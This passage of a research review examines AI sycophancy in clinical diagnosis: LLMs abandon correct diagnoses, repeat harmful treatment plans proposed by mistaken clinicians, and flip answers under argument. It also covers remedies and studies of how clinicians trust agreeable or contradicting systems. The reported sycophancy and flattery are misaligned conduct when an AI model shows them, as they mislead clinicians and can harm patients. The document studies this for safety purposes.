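Taken at face value, the averages suggest that telling the model what one thinks would improve its list overall, as long as the clinician's own list contained the correct diagnosis in more than about 21% of cases (5.4 ÷ 25.8). But the gains go to clinicians who had already listed the correct diagnosis. They may still get a more useful ranking, since expert reasoning also moved the correct diagnosis into first place more often. When clinicians have missed the diagnosis, sharing their opinion makes the model less likely to supply it, which is the main reason for asking.

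The misleading lists were also fairly mild. They left out the correct diagnosis and suggested next steps that pointed away from it, but they did not argue against it or add a false one. GPT-4o could also list up to seven diagnoses of its own. Even so, the lists caused it to omit the correct diagnosis in about half of the replies that would otherwise have included it.

Mistakes by real clinicians can do far more damage. Lopez and colleagues took 25 answers from the Everett trial in which a physician had missed both the diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it, and gave them to GPT-4o with the original cases. On three of the five cases, GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis every time, with or without the physicians' answers. On a fourth, the rate fell from 100% without the answers to 77.5% with them. On the last, which nine physicians had missed, it fell from 90.0% to 2.2%. A drop this large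 on one case can be missed in an average over many.

Some of the published cases may have been in the models' training data, which could help the models keep the right answer. The paper reports no consistent advantage on older cases, but its detailed results show one for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On cases published before that model's training data ended, misleading reasoning did not lower its rate of correct answers (74.8% alone, 75.8% misled). On later cases, the rate fell from 66.0% to 58.5%. The later cases may have been harder, but doctors would be using the model on new cases, so the later figures are the better guide for this model.

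### Repeating a harmful plan

The misleading clinician also proposed bad next steps. In a case of pernicious anaemia (a failure to absorb vitamin B12), these included high-dose steroids and sending the patient home with iron tablets. Physicians rated the harm each proposal could cause on a World Health Organization scale and classed 246 as harmful. A language model then judged which of these each reply endorsed.

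| Share of harmful proposals repeated at least once in 20 replies | Mild harm | Moderate | Severe | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 21 configurations | 58% | 55% | 41% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 88% | 90% | 78% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59% | 48% | 38% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 39% | 34% | 31% | 11% |

Most configurations repeated proposals less often as the potential harm increased, but GPT-4o's rate hardly changed. The percentages imply that only 27 proposals were in the most serious group and that GPT-4o repeated 21 of them.

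These rates look worse than what a clinician would see in practice because a proposal counts in full even if it appeared in only one of 20 replies, and most people ask once. The rates also include proposals that the model would have made on its own, such as ordering a scan that the patient didn't need. When harmful proposals are counted per reply and compared with the model working alone, misleading reasoning raised their share by 34 percentage points for GPT-4o and by at most half a point for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's row in the table therefore mostly reflects harmful proposals that it occasionally makes on its own, while GPT-4o's reflects its adoption of the clinician's plan.

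### What agreement is worth

A clinician has good reason to feel more confident when an independent system gives the same answer, but copying undermines that confidence. As a simplified example of the independent case, suppose each case has only two possible answers, the clinician is right 75% of the time, the system is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 60% of cases (0.75 × 0.80) and both are wrong in 5% (0.25 × 0.20). They therefore agree in 65% of cases, and when they agree they are right 92% of the time (60 ÷ 65).

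Now suppose the system copies the clinician in a random half of cases and works independently in the other half. In the copied half, they always agree and are right 75% of the time, the same as the clinician alone. Across all cases, they agree 82.5% of the time and are both right 67.5% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 82% of the time.

| | Never copies | Copies in half of cases | Always copies |
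|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which they agree | 65% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Chance of being right when they agree | 92% | 82% | 75% |
| Cases in which the system flags a clinician's error | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| System's own accuracy | 80% | 77.5% | 75% |

A hospital that checked only the system's accuracy would hardly notice the difference between the first two columns. When the system copies the clinician half the time instead of never, its accuracy falls by only 2.5 points, but it catches half as many of the clinician's errors. When the two agree, a clinician who believes the system is independent would also put the chance of being right at 92%, although it is 82%. Disagreements are equally informative in both columns, since the system is right in 57% of them, but there are fewer in the second.

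If the same misleading symptom fools both the clinician and the system, their agreement is worth less even without copying. If both were wrong in 15% of cases instead of 5%, with the same individual accuracy, agreement would again mean only an 82% chance of being right. But when there are many possible answers, two independent readers who are both wrong will seldom name the same disease, so independent agreement means more than a 92% chance of being right, and copying reduces its value more. If they gave the same wrong answer in only a fifth of the cases where both were wrong, agreement would mean a 98% chance of being right without copying and 84% with copying in half of cases.

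A paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add to each other instead of cancelling out, according to *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026), a newsletter for clinicians. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) describes the same danger as a loop, in which the clinician's wrong assumption shapes the model's response, and that confident response seems to validate the assumption. The second half of the loop depends on how the clinician reacts, which Lopez and colleagues did not measure.

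### When the clinician argues back

A clinician who does get a different answer can dispute it, and the model's best response depends on who is right. Lopez and colleagues therefore measured two rates. They asked each model to choose one final diagnosis from its list, using only lists that contained the correct one. If the model chose wrongly, a clinician argued for the correct diagnosis. The model's corrigibility is the share of these wrong choices that it corrected. If the model chose correctly, a clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis. Its resilience is the share of these correct choices that it kept. Each argument included five supporting reasons drawn from the case. An ideal adviser would score close to 100% on both.

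| Model | Corrigibility | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | 94% | 25% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 54% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 93–94% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 12% | 93% |

GPT-4o switched to the clinician's view almost every time, whichever side the clinician took. Reasoning made GPT-5 far harder to mislead, but it also made the model reject nearly three-quarters of correct arguments. GPT-5 with reasoning would look like the more honest model on a test that used only mistaken users, because such a test would miss its resistance to correct arguments.

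The two rates also indicate how much a clinician can learn when a model rejects their argument. Suppose the doctor argues for pneumonia and the model still answers "embolism". GPT-5 without reasoning rejected 54% of wrong arguments and 14% of correct ones. It is about four times as likely to reject the argument when the doctor is wrong, so a rejection should worry the doctor. GPT-5 with reasoning rejected about 94% of wrong arguments and 73% of correct ones. Its rejection is only 1.3 times as likely when the doctor is wrong, so it adds little to the model's first answer.

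GPT-5 with reasoning gave in to correct arguments more than four times as often as to wrong ones. It rarely yields, but when it does, the doctor probably has a point. For GPT-5 without reasoning, the ratio is just under two. GPT-4o gave in to 100% of correct arguments and 97% of wrong ones, so its agreement after an argument is almost no evidence that the doctor is right. These ratios are rough, because the correct arguments came up only in cases that the model had initially got wrong, and those were probably harder.

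In 20 of the 21 configurations, models accepted a plausible wrong diagnosis more often than one that the test results contradicted or that only a novice would suggest. GPT-4o still accepted 79% of the novice-level suggestions, and Llama 3.3 accepted nearly everything.

Giving reasons for a wrong diagnosis had opposite effects on different models. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis in 46% of cases when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong one, and in 17% when the clinician only asserted it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 43% with reasons and 74% without. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine an explicit argument more critically and treat an assertion as the judgement of an authority, though their experiments can't confirm this. A doctor who learned from using GPT-5 that an unexplained opinion does little harm would be badly wrong about Claude.

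### Remedies and what they cost

The researchers tried three remedies that a hospital could use without retraining a model: changes to the prompt, a vote over repeated answers, and more reasoning. The first two reduced the repetition of harmful proposals:

| Potential harm | Prompt changes (three models) | Majority vote (21 configurations) |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 53% → 21% | 58% → 22% |
| Moderate | 54% → 19% | 55% → 23% |
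| Severe | 31% → 24% | 41% → 10% |
| Death | 30% → 24% | 32% → 5% |

Lopez and colleagues tested three prompts that cast doubt on the clinician's reasoning, using GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In the first, the clinician's notes began with "I am not confident in my diagnostic reasoning for this case" and asked the model to ignore them in reaching its conclusions. In the second, the system prompt described the user as inexperienced and "highly prone to making mistakes". The third combined the two. Without these prompts, misleading reasoning had lowered the models' rates of finding the diagnosis by 10.4, 3.2 and 2.9 percentage points, respectively. Each prompt eliminated this drop in all three models without reducing the benefit of expert reasoning.

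The recovery was only partial. The correct diagnosis returned to the list, but for GPT-5 and Gemini it seldom moved up to first place. The prompts also did little to stop models from repeating the most dangerous proposals. GPT-5 repeated between 37% and 52% of the potentially fatal ones with the prompts and 41% without them. Because the wording combines an admission of doubt with an instruction to disregard the clinician, the experiment can't show whether expressing doubt alone is enough. A doctor who is confident and wrong also has no reason to add the sentence, so a hospital would have to insert it automatically.

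Another problem with the harm figures is that the paper's sample prompt for a misleading clinician who states uncertainty contains the expert's diagnoses and next steps instead of the misleading ones. The diagnostic results suggest that this is a copying error in the supplement, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the diagnosis in 73% of the misled runs with this prompt, against about 90% when it received the expert's list. The next steps can't be checked this way. If the actual runs contained the expert's steps, harmful proposals became rarer simply because the model had none to copy.

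The researchers used a majority vote that kept a proposal only if it appeared in more than half of a model's 20 replies. This cut repetition of potentially fatal proposals from 32% to 5% on average, and to zero in 10 of the 21 configurations. It also removed about a fifth of the helpful next steps that an expert had suggested. For the Gemini models, only 51% to 55% of the helpful steps remained, because those models repeated fewer proposals of every kind.

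However, the comparison overstates the benefit of the vote. The figures before the vote count every proposal that appeared in at least one of 20 replies, but a doctor who asked once would have had only a 5% chance of seeing a proposal that appeared in just one. The vote removes these rare proposals, but a proposal that appears in 12 of 20 replies passes and then reaches every user. After the vote, GPT-4o still endorsed 30% of the potentially fatal proposals and Llama 3.3 endorsed 33%. Repeated sampling protects against a model's inconsistency, but the models that follow the clinician most closely do so consistently. It also means paying for 20 answers instead of one, and Lopez and colleagues did not report how well a smaller number would work.

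More reasoning reduced the harm from misleading notes in some models but not all. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points to these notes without reasoning and 1.7 points at its highest reasoning setting, while Qwen3's loss shrank from 11.7 to 3.9. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent improvement as its reasoning budget grew, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce harmful proposals across models from different companies. The setting that protected GPT-5's first answer also made it stubborn in later argument. Lopez and colleagues therefore advise clinicians to treat such a model as a separate second opinion rather than a discussion partner.

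For models that give in easily, they recommend getting the model's list before entering any opinion. The opinion then can't influence the list, so the model doesn't have to be told to resist it. Zuo and colleagues (2026, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*) similarly found that changing the prompt gave limited protection against biased input from patients. Diagnosis held up better when they separated the part of the system that converses from the part that reasons about the case. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests that future studies test recording the clinician's and the model's judgements before either influences the other.

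Starting a new conversation may not keep clinicians' opinions out of the prompt, because medical records often contain earlier doctors' suspicions, from the reason for referral to the question written on a scan request. Lopez and colleagues removed the clinicians' reasoning from the published cases before measuring how the models performed alone. If a hospital pastes in the whole record without doing this, the model may repeat the working diagnosis from the referral letter even if the doctor using it has typed no opinion.

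## What clinicians do when the system contradicts them

Most of the evidence on whether clinicians change their minds when a system contradicts them comes from studies of image classifiers, not chatbots. In the usual experiment, clinicians first read a set of images alone and later read them again with the classifier's answers. Researchers then check whether clinicians changed their diagnosis on the images where they had first disagreed with the classifier.

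### How often clinicians change their diagnosis

Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler, whose list of errors prompted the melanoma exchange, said the most common error was overriding a correct system, and noted that earlier studies had blamed this on distrust of the system's "black box" logic. Wies and colleagues checked this against the readings of 109 clinicians, who had judged the same moles alone, with a plain classifier and with one that explained its answers. In 359 cases, the classifier was right and the clinician's own diagnosis was wrong. Clinicians kept the wrong diagnosis in almost half of these cases, 170 with the plain classifier and 160 with the explanations, a difference of only 10 errors.

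Clinicians also switched to the classifier's answer in 64 of the 146 cases where it wrongly contradicted their correct diagnosis. With explanations, they accepted 55% of its correct contradictions and 44% of its wrong ones, so their decision depended only slightly on whether the classifier was right. Some of these changes probably had nothing to do with the classifier, because the readings were at least two weeks apart and people don't always judge an image the same way twice. Clinicians abandoned a correct diagnosis in 58 of 853 readings (7%) even when the classifier agreed with them.

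Doctors were far more willing to defer to the system in a study of ear disease. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 doctors, from junior residents to professors of otology, to classify 100 endoscope images. Each image showed chronic ear infection, fluid behind the eardrum or neither. Three months later, the doctors repeated the task with access to the answers of a classifier that was right on 95 of the images.

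The doctors' first diagnosis differed from the classifier's in 499 of 1,300 readings. They accepted the classifier's answer in 395 of these (79.2%), and 95.9% of the accepted answers were right. When they rejected it, their final diagnosis was right in 31.7% of cases. The classifier was right in nearly all the disagreements, so these percentages don't show how well the doctors told good advice from bad. The published counts imply that they accepted about 85% of the classifier's correct contradictions and between a quarter and a third of its wrong ones.

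Endoscopists were much harder to persuade in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025). The 22 participants watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, and judged whether each showed early cancer or its precursors. The paper reports that they disregarded correct advice in 16% of cases, but that is a share of all 1,034 decisions, including the many in which the endoscopist and the system agreed from the start. In the 240 decisions where the two disagreed, the endoscopists stayed wrong 154 times, or 64%. Some of these disagreements may have been about where a lesion was, since the paper lists errors of location among the frequent mistakes.

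The table compares the three studies, using figures calculated from their published counts. The melanoma column refers to the classifier with explanations.

| | Melanoma | Middle-ear disease | Barrett's oesophagus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 505 | 499 | 310 |
| Correct contradictions accepted | 55% | 84–87% | 36% |
| Wrong contradictions accepted | 44% | 25–33% | 29% |
| Disagreements in which the system was right | 71% | 87–90% | 77% |
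| Disagreements in which the clinician's final diagnosis was right | 56% | 83% | 44% |

In all three studies, clinicians would have been right more often if they had accepted the system's answer every time it contradicted them. Roser and colleagues estimate that doing so would have corrected about 16% more cases. But it would also have overturned 55 correct decisions by endoscopists, so the net gain would have been about 11 percentage points.

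A hospital can't safely turn this into a rule, because a classifier may do much worse on the hospital's patients than on a test set. Yi and colleagues, for example, kept only images on which two specialists had agreed, which probably removed the hardest ones. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, deliberately used a classifier that had performed well in the laboratory and poorly on hospital X-rays. It was right on 12 of the 21 examinations in their study, so always following it would have been little better than tossing a coin.

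### Contradiction straight after a decision

A doctor who last saw an ear image three months ago has probably forgotten the first diagnosis and may not feel contradicted. But a chatbot contradicts an opinion seconds after the doctor types it. In *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, Ryan, Yang and colleagues came closer to that situation. They described a patient with symptoms of depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder to 420 US primary care physicians. The physicians decided whether the patient was a good candidate for an antidepressant or a referral, saw a hypothetical AI tool's recommendation, which was randomly for or against, and then decided again.

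When the tool recommended a treatment that physicians had decided against, 66.7% of them switched, compared with 21.6% when it recommended against a treatment they had favoured. Even when the tool agreed with them, 18.2% of physicians who had opposed treatment and 4.6% of those who had favoured it changed their minds. Contradiction therefore added about 48 percentage points to the rate of switching towards treatment and 17 points to the rate of switching away from it.

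The paper concludes that physicians told not to treat changed their decisions equally often whether the tool had contradicted them (21.6%) or agreed with them (18.2%). But these two groups had started with opposite opinions. Among physicians who had favoured treatment, contradiction raised the rate of switching from 4.6% to 21.6%, so advice against treatment did have an effect, though a smaller one.

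The physicians also underestimated how much they relied on the tool. Of those who had opposed treatment and then saw the tool recommend it, 66.7% changed their decision, but only 26.7% thought they would have decided differently without the tool. A hospital that asks its doctors how much a system influences them may get a serious underestimate.

### Justified rejection and algorithm aversion

A clinician who rejects a correct contradiction isn't necessarily averse to algorithms. The clinician can't tell at the time which answer is right and has to weigh their own confidence against the system's record. Suppose a task has two possible answers, the system is right 80% of the time, and a doctor is 90% sure of a diagnosis before seeing the system disagree. If the doctor's confidence is well founded and the errors are independent, the disagreement lowers the odds on the doctor's diagnosis from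 9 to 1 to 9 to 4, which is a 69% chance of being right. The doctor should keep the diagnosis but will be wrong in 31% of such cases. A doctor who was only 70% sure beforehand should switch to the system's answer.

The melanoma, ear and Barrett's studies all had a reference diagnosis, so they can show which rejections of the system's advice were wrong, but not why clinicians made them. Roser and colleagues label all 165 decisions that went against correct advice as algorithm aversion, but some of those endoscopists may have had good grounds for confidence and been unlucky. Ryan and colleagues' cases had no right answer, so clinicians who rejected the advice could have been prudent or prejudiced. To isolate aversion, researchers have to compare how clinicians respond to equally good advice from a machine and from a source that isn't a machine.

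*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) examined how 372 Danish primary care physicians revised their judgments after receiving a test result. Each physician read six written cases of a possible urinary tract infection, estimated the probability of infection and decided whether to prescribe an antibiotic. The physician then received a test result and answered both questions again. For some physicians, the result came from a urine dipstick, a test strip they used routinely, and for the others it came from a hypothetical AI tool that analysed the patient's records. The researchers told both groups that the test detected 80% of infections and correctly cleared 60% of uninfected patients.

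Those two figures determine how much a result should change a physician's estimate of infection. A positive result is twice as likely in an infected patient (80%) as in an uninfected one (40%), so it doubles the odds of infection. A negative result is a third as likely (20% against 60%), so it cuts the odds to a third. A physician who starts at 50% should go up to 67% after a positive result or down to 25% after a negative one, whichever test produced it. Dipstick results actually moved the physicians' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, and AI results moved them by 10.9, or 41% less.

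This average combines two different responses. Of the physicians who received AI results, 34.1% largely ignored them, changing their estimates by less than three points in most cases. Only 6.7% of those who received dipstick results did the same. The rest of the AI group responded to a positive AI result as strongly as physicians in the dipstick group did to a positive dipstick, but they still gave too little weight to negative AI results, which were more informative. Huang and colleagues attribute this to training, since Danish physicians learn that a negative dipstick helps to rule out infection but have no such rule for an AI tool.

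The effect also appeared in treatment decisions. Physicians were 15 percentage points less likely to stop prescribing after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick, but equally likely to start after a positive result from either. Together with Ryan and colleagues' results, this suggests that doctors will be less willing to follow a system's advice against a treatment than its advice for one.

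One weakness of the comparison is that the AI tool drew on the patient's records, and the physicians had already taken some of that information into account, such as other illnesses and current prescriptions. A careful physician could therefore give the AI result less weight than a dipstick result, which adds new information. But the physicians showed no sign of reasoning this way. In a second part of the experiment, they received both results together, and the researchers told some of them that the AI tool had already used the dipstick result. Those physicians should have moved about 7 points less than the others, but they moved just as far. Aversion to the AI tool is therefore the more likely explanation, at least when the tool is unfamiliar and the case is a written one. Doctors who already use a chatbot every day might respond differently.

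### Why clinicians discount a machine's advice

One proposed mechanism is that people demand more evidence before they decide whether to accept a machine's advice. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a model in which evidence for "agree" and "disagree" builds up until one reaches a threshold. A higher threshold makes a decision slower and more careful. In two experiments, each with 46 members of the public, participants looked at X-rays and accepted or rejected advice about whether a bone was broken. They took 90 milliseconds longer over advice labelled as AI than over advice from other participants, and 47 milliseconds longer than over advice from radiologists. In the model, a higher threshold explained the delay, although the evidence for this was weaker in the second experiment.

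This mechanism explains hesitation better than refusal. Participants generally had a higher threshold for both accepting and rejecting advice from AI than from radiologists, but in the first experiment they agreed with the two sources equally often. In the second, they accepted correct "not fractured" advice in 92% of cases when it came from radiologists and 88% when it came from AI. A difference this small could hardly make a third of physicians ignore a tool, and nobody has shown that clinicians' thresholds behave the same way.

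Clinicians' confidence in their own expertise may also explain why they disregard the system. The experts in Roser and colleagues' study were more confident than the non-experts with or without AI, whether or not the system was right. The researchers suggest that this confidence led the experts to prefer their own judgement. Dislike of the system can't have been the reason, because the experts rated its usability higher than the non-experts did (86 against 74 out of 100). When the researchers asked endoscopists why they had disregarded the system, many could only say that it "did not feel right".

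Clinicians may also have information that the system lacks, which can make it rational to discount its advice. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) studied 16 kidney and maternity clinicians in China who used a system that predicts a patient's risk from their records. One resident spoke of the system's "observational blind spots", such as subtle changes in a patient's mental state or swelling that a doctor notices at the bedside.

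In the ear study, the doctors and the classifier saw identical still images, so the doctors had no extra information to justify rejecting its answers. Such studies are therefore a poor guide to the wards, where a doctor who has examined the patient will more often be right to reject the system's answer. The system can also have more information than the doctor. Danish physicians who mentioned that the AI tool drew on more data than they had were more likely to use its results. Those who expressed scepticism or complained that they couldn't see how it worked were less likely to.

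Whether a contradiction is useful can depend on the reasons the system gives. One kidney doctor in Zhu and colleagues' study normally focused on albumin and potassium, but the system emphasised sodium and parathyroid hormone. The doctor said this "opened up my thinking" and would prompt a search of the literature. A chief physician lost trust in the system when it gave weight to cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, in a way that contradicted conventional knowledge. Another was put off when the system's language model reported digestive disease in a patient whose record showed none.

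In each case, the clinician judged the system's reasons against what they already knew. This works well for catching nonsense, such as the invented digestive disease. It is less reliable when the clinician's own knowledge is wrong or incomplete, because a correct but unfamiliar reason can seem as implausible as a wrong one. The interviews don't establish whether the system was right about sodium or cystatin C.

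### Other responses to a contradiction

A clinician can also treat the system's answer as a reason to look again. Rainey and colleagues gave 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones the option of answering that the AI had not changed their mind but had made them reconsider. After seeing the classifier's diagnosis, the students chose this answer 27.0% of the time and the qualified radiographers 12.9%. Counting only changed diagnoses would treat these answers as showing no effect. In the ear study, 14 of the 104 rejections ended in a diagnosis that was neither the doctor's first nor the classifier's.

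Zhu and colleagues examined screen recordings to see how clinicians checked the system. Senior clinicians inspected individual points on a patient's risk curve an average of 2.1 times, versus 0.6 for juniors. They also compared the patient's history with current results more often. The researchers call this adversarial verification, because the seniors were testing the system's logic. The juniors mostly used its summary as a starting point for their own analysis. However, only three juniors had usable recordings, and the researchers did not separate cases where the clinician and the system disagreed.

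In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) argue that a system can be useful without persuading anyone to accept its recommendation. They observed six intensive-care teams on their rounds, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while treating patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one case, every version of the AI display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics and nine of those prescribed them. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them.

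One physician said they would not have thought of diuretics without the display unless the patient's breathing had worsened. The physicians saw the display before committing to a plan, so this isn't strictly a response to contradiction. But it suggests that a system could help a mistaken doctor by showing an option they had missed, even if they reject its overall recommendation.

### Whether experts resist and novices yield

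Researchers often describe experts as resistant to AI advice and novices as too ready to accept it. The ear study tests this in the most detail, because its counts show roughly how each group responded to right and wrong contradictions. The two rows with ranges are estimates based on those counts and the five images the classifier got wrong.

| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
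|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the classifier | 76 | 187 | 236 |
| Classifier's answer accepted | 66% | 84% | 80% |
| Accepted when the classifier was right | 76–79% | 90–94% | 82–85% |
| Accepted when the classifier was wrong | 13–15% | 20–26% | 36–53% |
| Right after rejecting the classifier's answer | 42% | 47% | 17% |

The professors resisted more and rejected nearly all of the classifier's wrong advice. But they also rejected more of its correct advice, and with its help they were less accurate (89.7%) than the senior residents (93.8%). The junior residents were the most easily misled but not the most willing to accept a correction, and when they rejected the classifier's answer, they were usually wrong. The study included only three professors, who accepted wrong advice twice in total, so the differences between the groups are uncertain.

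The Barrett's study supports the claim less strongly. The four experts kept a wrong diagnosis in 72% of the cases where the system correctly contradicted them, and the 18 non-experts did so in 62%, a gap that chance could explain. Both groups accepted wrong contradictions at almost the same rate (28% and 29%), so the experts' extra resistance did not protect them from the system's errors.

In the melanoma data, by contrast, the weakest clinicians resisted the AI at least as often as the strongest, though the numbers are small. Rosenbacke and colleagues had argued that AI "helped stamp out true conflict errors" among the weakest clinicians. Wies and colleagues replied that the 20 weakest had rejected the AI's correct answer in 52 of 104 true conflicts, slightly more often than clinicians overall. The 15 strongest rejected it in 6 of 13. In false conflicts, the strongest accepted its wrong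 answer in 12 of 26 cases and the weakest in 6 of 24.

Wies and colleagues did accept Rosenbacke's point that the best clinicians lost accuracy. These clinicians made 26 errors without AI and 38 with it. Part of this rise is probably an artefact, because the researchers picked the best clinicians by their scores on the unaided readings, and people picked for high scores tend to do worse the next time. Eight of the 38 errors occurred when the classifier had agreed with a correct diagnosis, so its advice can't have caused them.

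In Rainey and colleagues' study, student radiographers reported changing their minds after seeing the classifier's diagnosis in 32.7% of cases, and qualified radiographers in 19.3%. These figures include cases in which the classifier agreed with them, so the effects on accuracy are more informative. When the classifier was right, its feedback raised the students' accuracy by 13.0 percentage points and the qualified radiographers' by 14.7. When it was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3. However, each participant saw only three examinations, and the differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant.

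Experts also have better reason to resist a system, because they are more often right when they disagree with it. Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, had 17 radiologists in Singapore read 500 mammograms with and without AI. When the radiologists and the AI disagreed, consultants were right in 45% of cases, senior residents in 37% and junior residents in 33%. The paper doesn't specify which readings these figures cover, but the counts fit only the readings with AI, so the radiologists had seen the system's output and still reported something else.

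Half of the women in that study had cancer, which made the AI's warnings far more reliable than they would be in routine screening. Consultants overruled a correct warning in about 16% of readings of women with cancer and a false one in about 8% of readings of women without it. If the same rates held in a population where 1% of women had cancer, consultants who overruled a warning would be right about 98% of the time, though they would still miss the same share of cancers. A high rejection rate in screening may therefore reflect sound judgement about false alarms, so a hospital can't identify aversion to the AI from that rate alone.

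Seniority is also a poor predictor of who will ignore a system altogether. The Danish physicians who disregarded the AI tool were similar to the others in age and in the quality of their antibiotic prescribing. They were more likely to work in clinics that relied on telephone consultations and made less use of email, video and microscopes.

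## Whether agreeable systems are trusted more than ones that contradict

A clinician who dislikes being contradicted by a chatbot can stop using it or switch to one that agrees more often. According to the argument that candour reduces trust, people find agreement pleasant and reassuring, trust a system more when it reassures them, and use the systems they trust, so an honest system loses users to an agreeable one. If so, a hospital that bought the more honest of two chatbots might catch fewer errors, because its doctors would consult the other one on their phones.

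The argument that agreement increases use by raising trust fails if any of its steps fails. People can like being agreed with and still see it as flattery, and a doctor can trust a system without using it. Most of the evidence that agreement raises trust comes from the general public, while the evidence linking trust to use comes mainly from clinicians.

### Experiments with the general public

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) describes three experiments about personal conflicts with 2,405 members of the US public. In two, participants imagined being someone whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed their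 actions or disapproved of them.

Participants trusted the sycophantic model more. In the live conversations and one of the imagined conflicts, they rated its competence 6% to 8% higher and its integrity 6% to 9% higher, or about half a point on a seven-point scale. They were also 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Many described it as "objective" or "honest", so they had not knowingly chosen comfort over honesty. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes another experiment in which agreeable models made people's views more extreme and more certain, yet people rated the replies as better and wanted to use the models again.

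Cheng and colleagues' experiments compared a model that agreed with the user to one that disapproved, so they can't separate a liking for agreement from a dislike of criticism. The researchers also tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The ordinary version had no special instructions, the candid version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, and the other two were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. Participants gave the candid version an average of 3.73 out of 5 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version. They trusted the sycophantic versions no more than the ordinary one.

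However, the ordinary version was already agreeable. It sided with the user in 71.7% of cases on a benchmark where an impartial model would do so about half the time, while the candid version did so in 54.8%. These results suggest that people trust a candid chatbot less than an ordinary, mildly sycophantic one, and that developers gain nothing by making the ordinary one more sycophantic. Clinicians would probably also compare a candid chatbot with an ordinary one, which may defer to them even more, since Ping and colleagues found that models gave in more often to users who said they were physicians.

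In other experiments, agreement lowered trust. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either moved towards their opinion or kept presenting both sides. Half of the chatbots also praised the user. Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale:

| | Moved towards the user's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
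|---|---|---|
| **With praise** | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| **Neutral tone** | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with participants made the chatbot seem less authentic when it also praised them, but more authentic when its tone was neutral. In the researchers' statistical model, how authentic the chatbot seemed affected how much participants trusted it. Twenty-six participants who had talked to the flattering, agreeable version expressed scepticism about it, and one compared it to a "yes man".

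*Flattering to Deceive* (2024) tested sycophancy about checkable facts with 100 participants. Those given a sycophantic model chose to rely on it only 58% of the time and trusted it less by the end, whereas trust rose in the group given an ordinary model. Cheng and colleagues' participants could not check the answers they received, because nobody can look up whether they behaved well in a quarrel. Medicine falls between these two cases. A CT scan will reveal a missed embolism within hours, but a doctor may never learn whether an antidepressant was the right choice for a patient.

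### Evidence from clinicians

The most direct evidence from clinicians comes from mental health. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024), mental health professionals and psychology students read cases along with assessments and triage recommendations from a mock AI system. Participants trusted the recommendations more and accepted them more readily when the recommendations matched their own initial diagnosis. Those who reported more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their judgement.

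The paper attributes this pattern to confirmation bias, but an unbiased clinician would also trust a matching recommendation more, because it is more likely to be right. In the earlier example of an independent system, the system was right in 92% of the cases where it agreed with the clinician and in 57% of those where it disagreed.

Agreement should also improve a clinician's opinion of the system as a whole. Suppose each case has two possible answers, and a clinician who is right 75% of the time thinks a new system is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 60% of the time). If the system's errors are independent of the clinician's, a good system will agree with the clinician in 70% of cases and a poor one in 55%. The clinician's estimate of the probability that the system is good should then rise from 50% to 56% after one agreement, or fall to 40% after one disagreement.

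This reasoning fails when the system has adapted its answer to the clinician's. A system that always copied the clinician would never disagree, and so would appear better than a good one. To demonstrate confirmation bias, researchers would have to show that agreement raises trust by more than the evidence justifies, or raises it even when clinicians know the system has seen their opinion.

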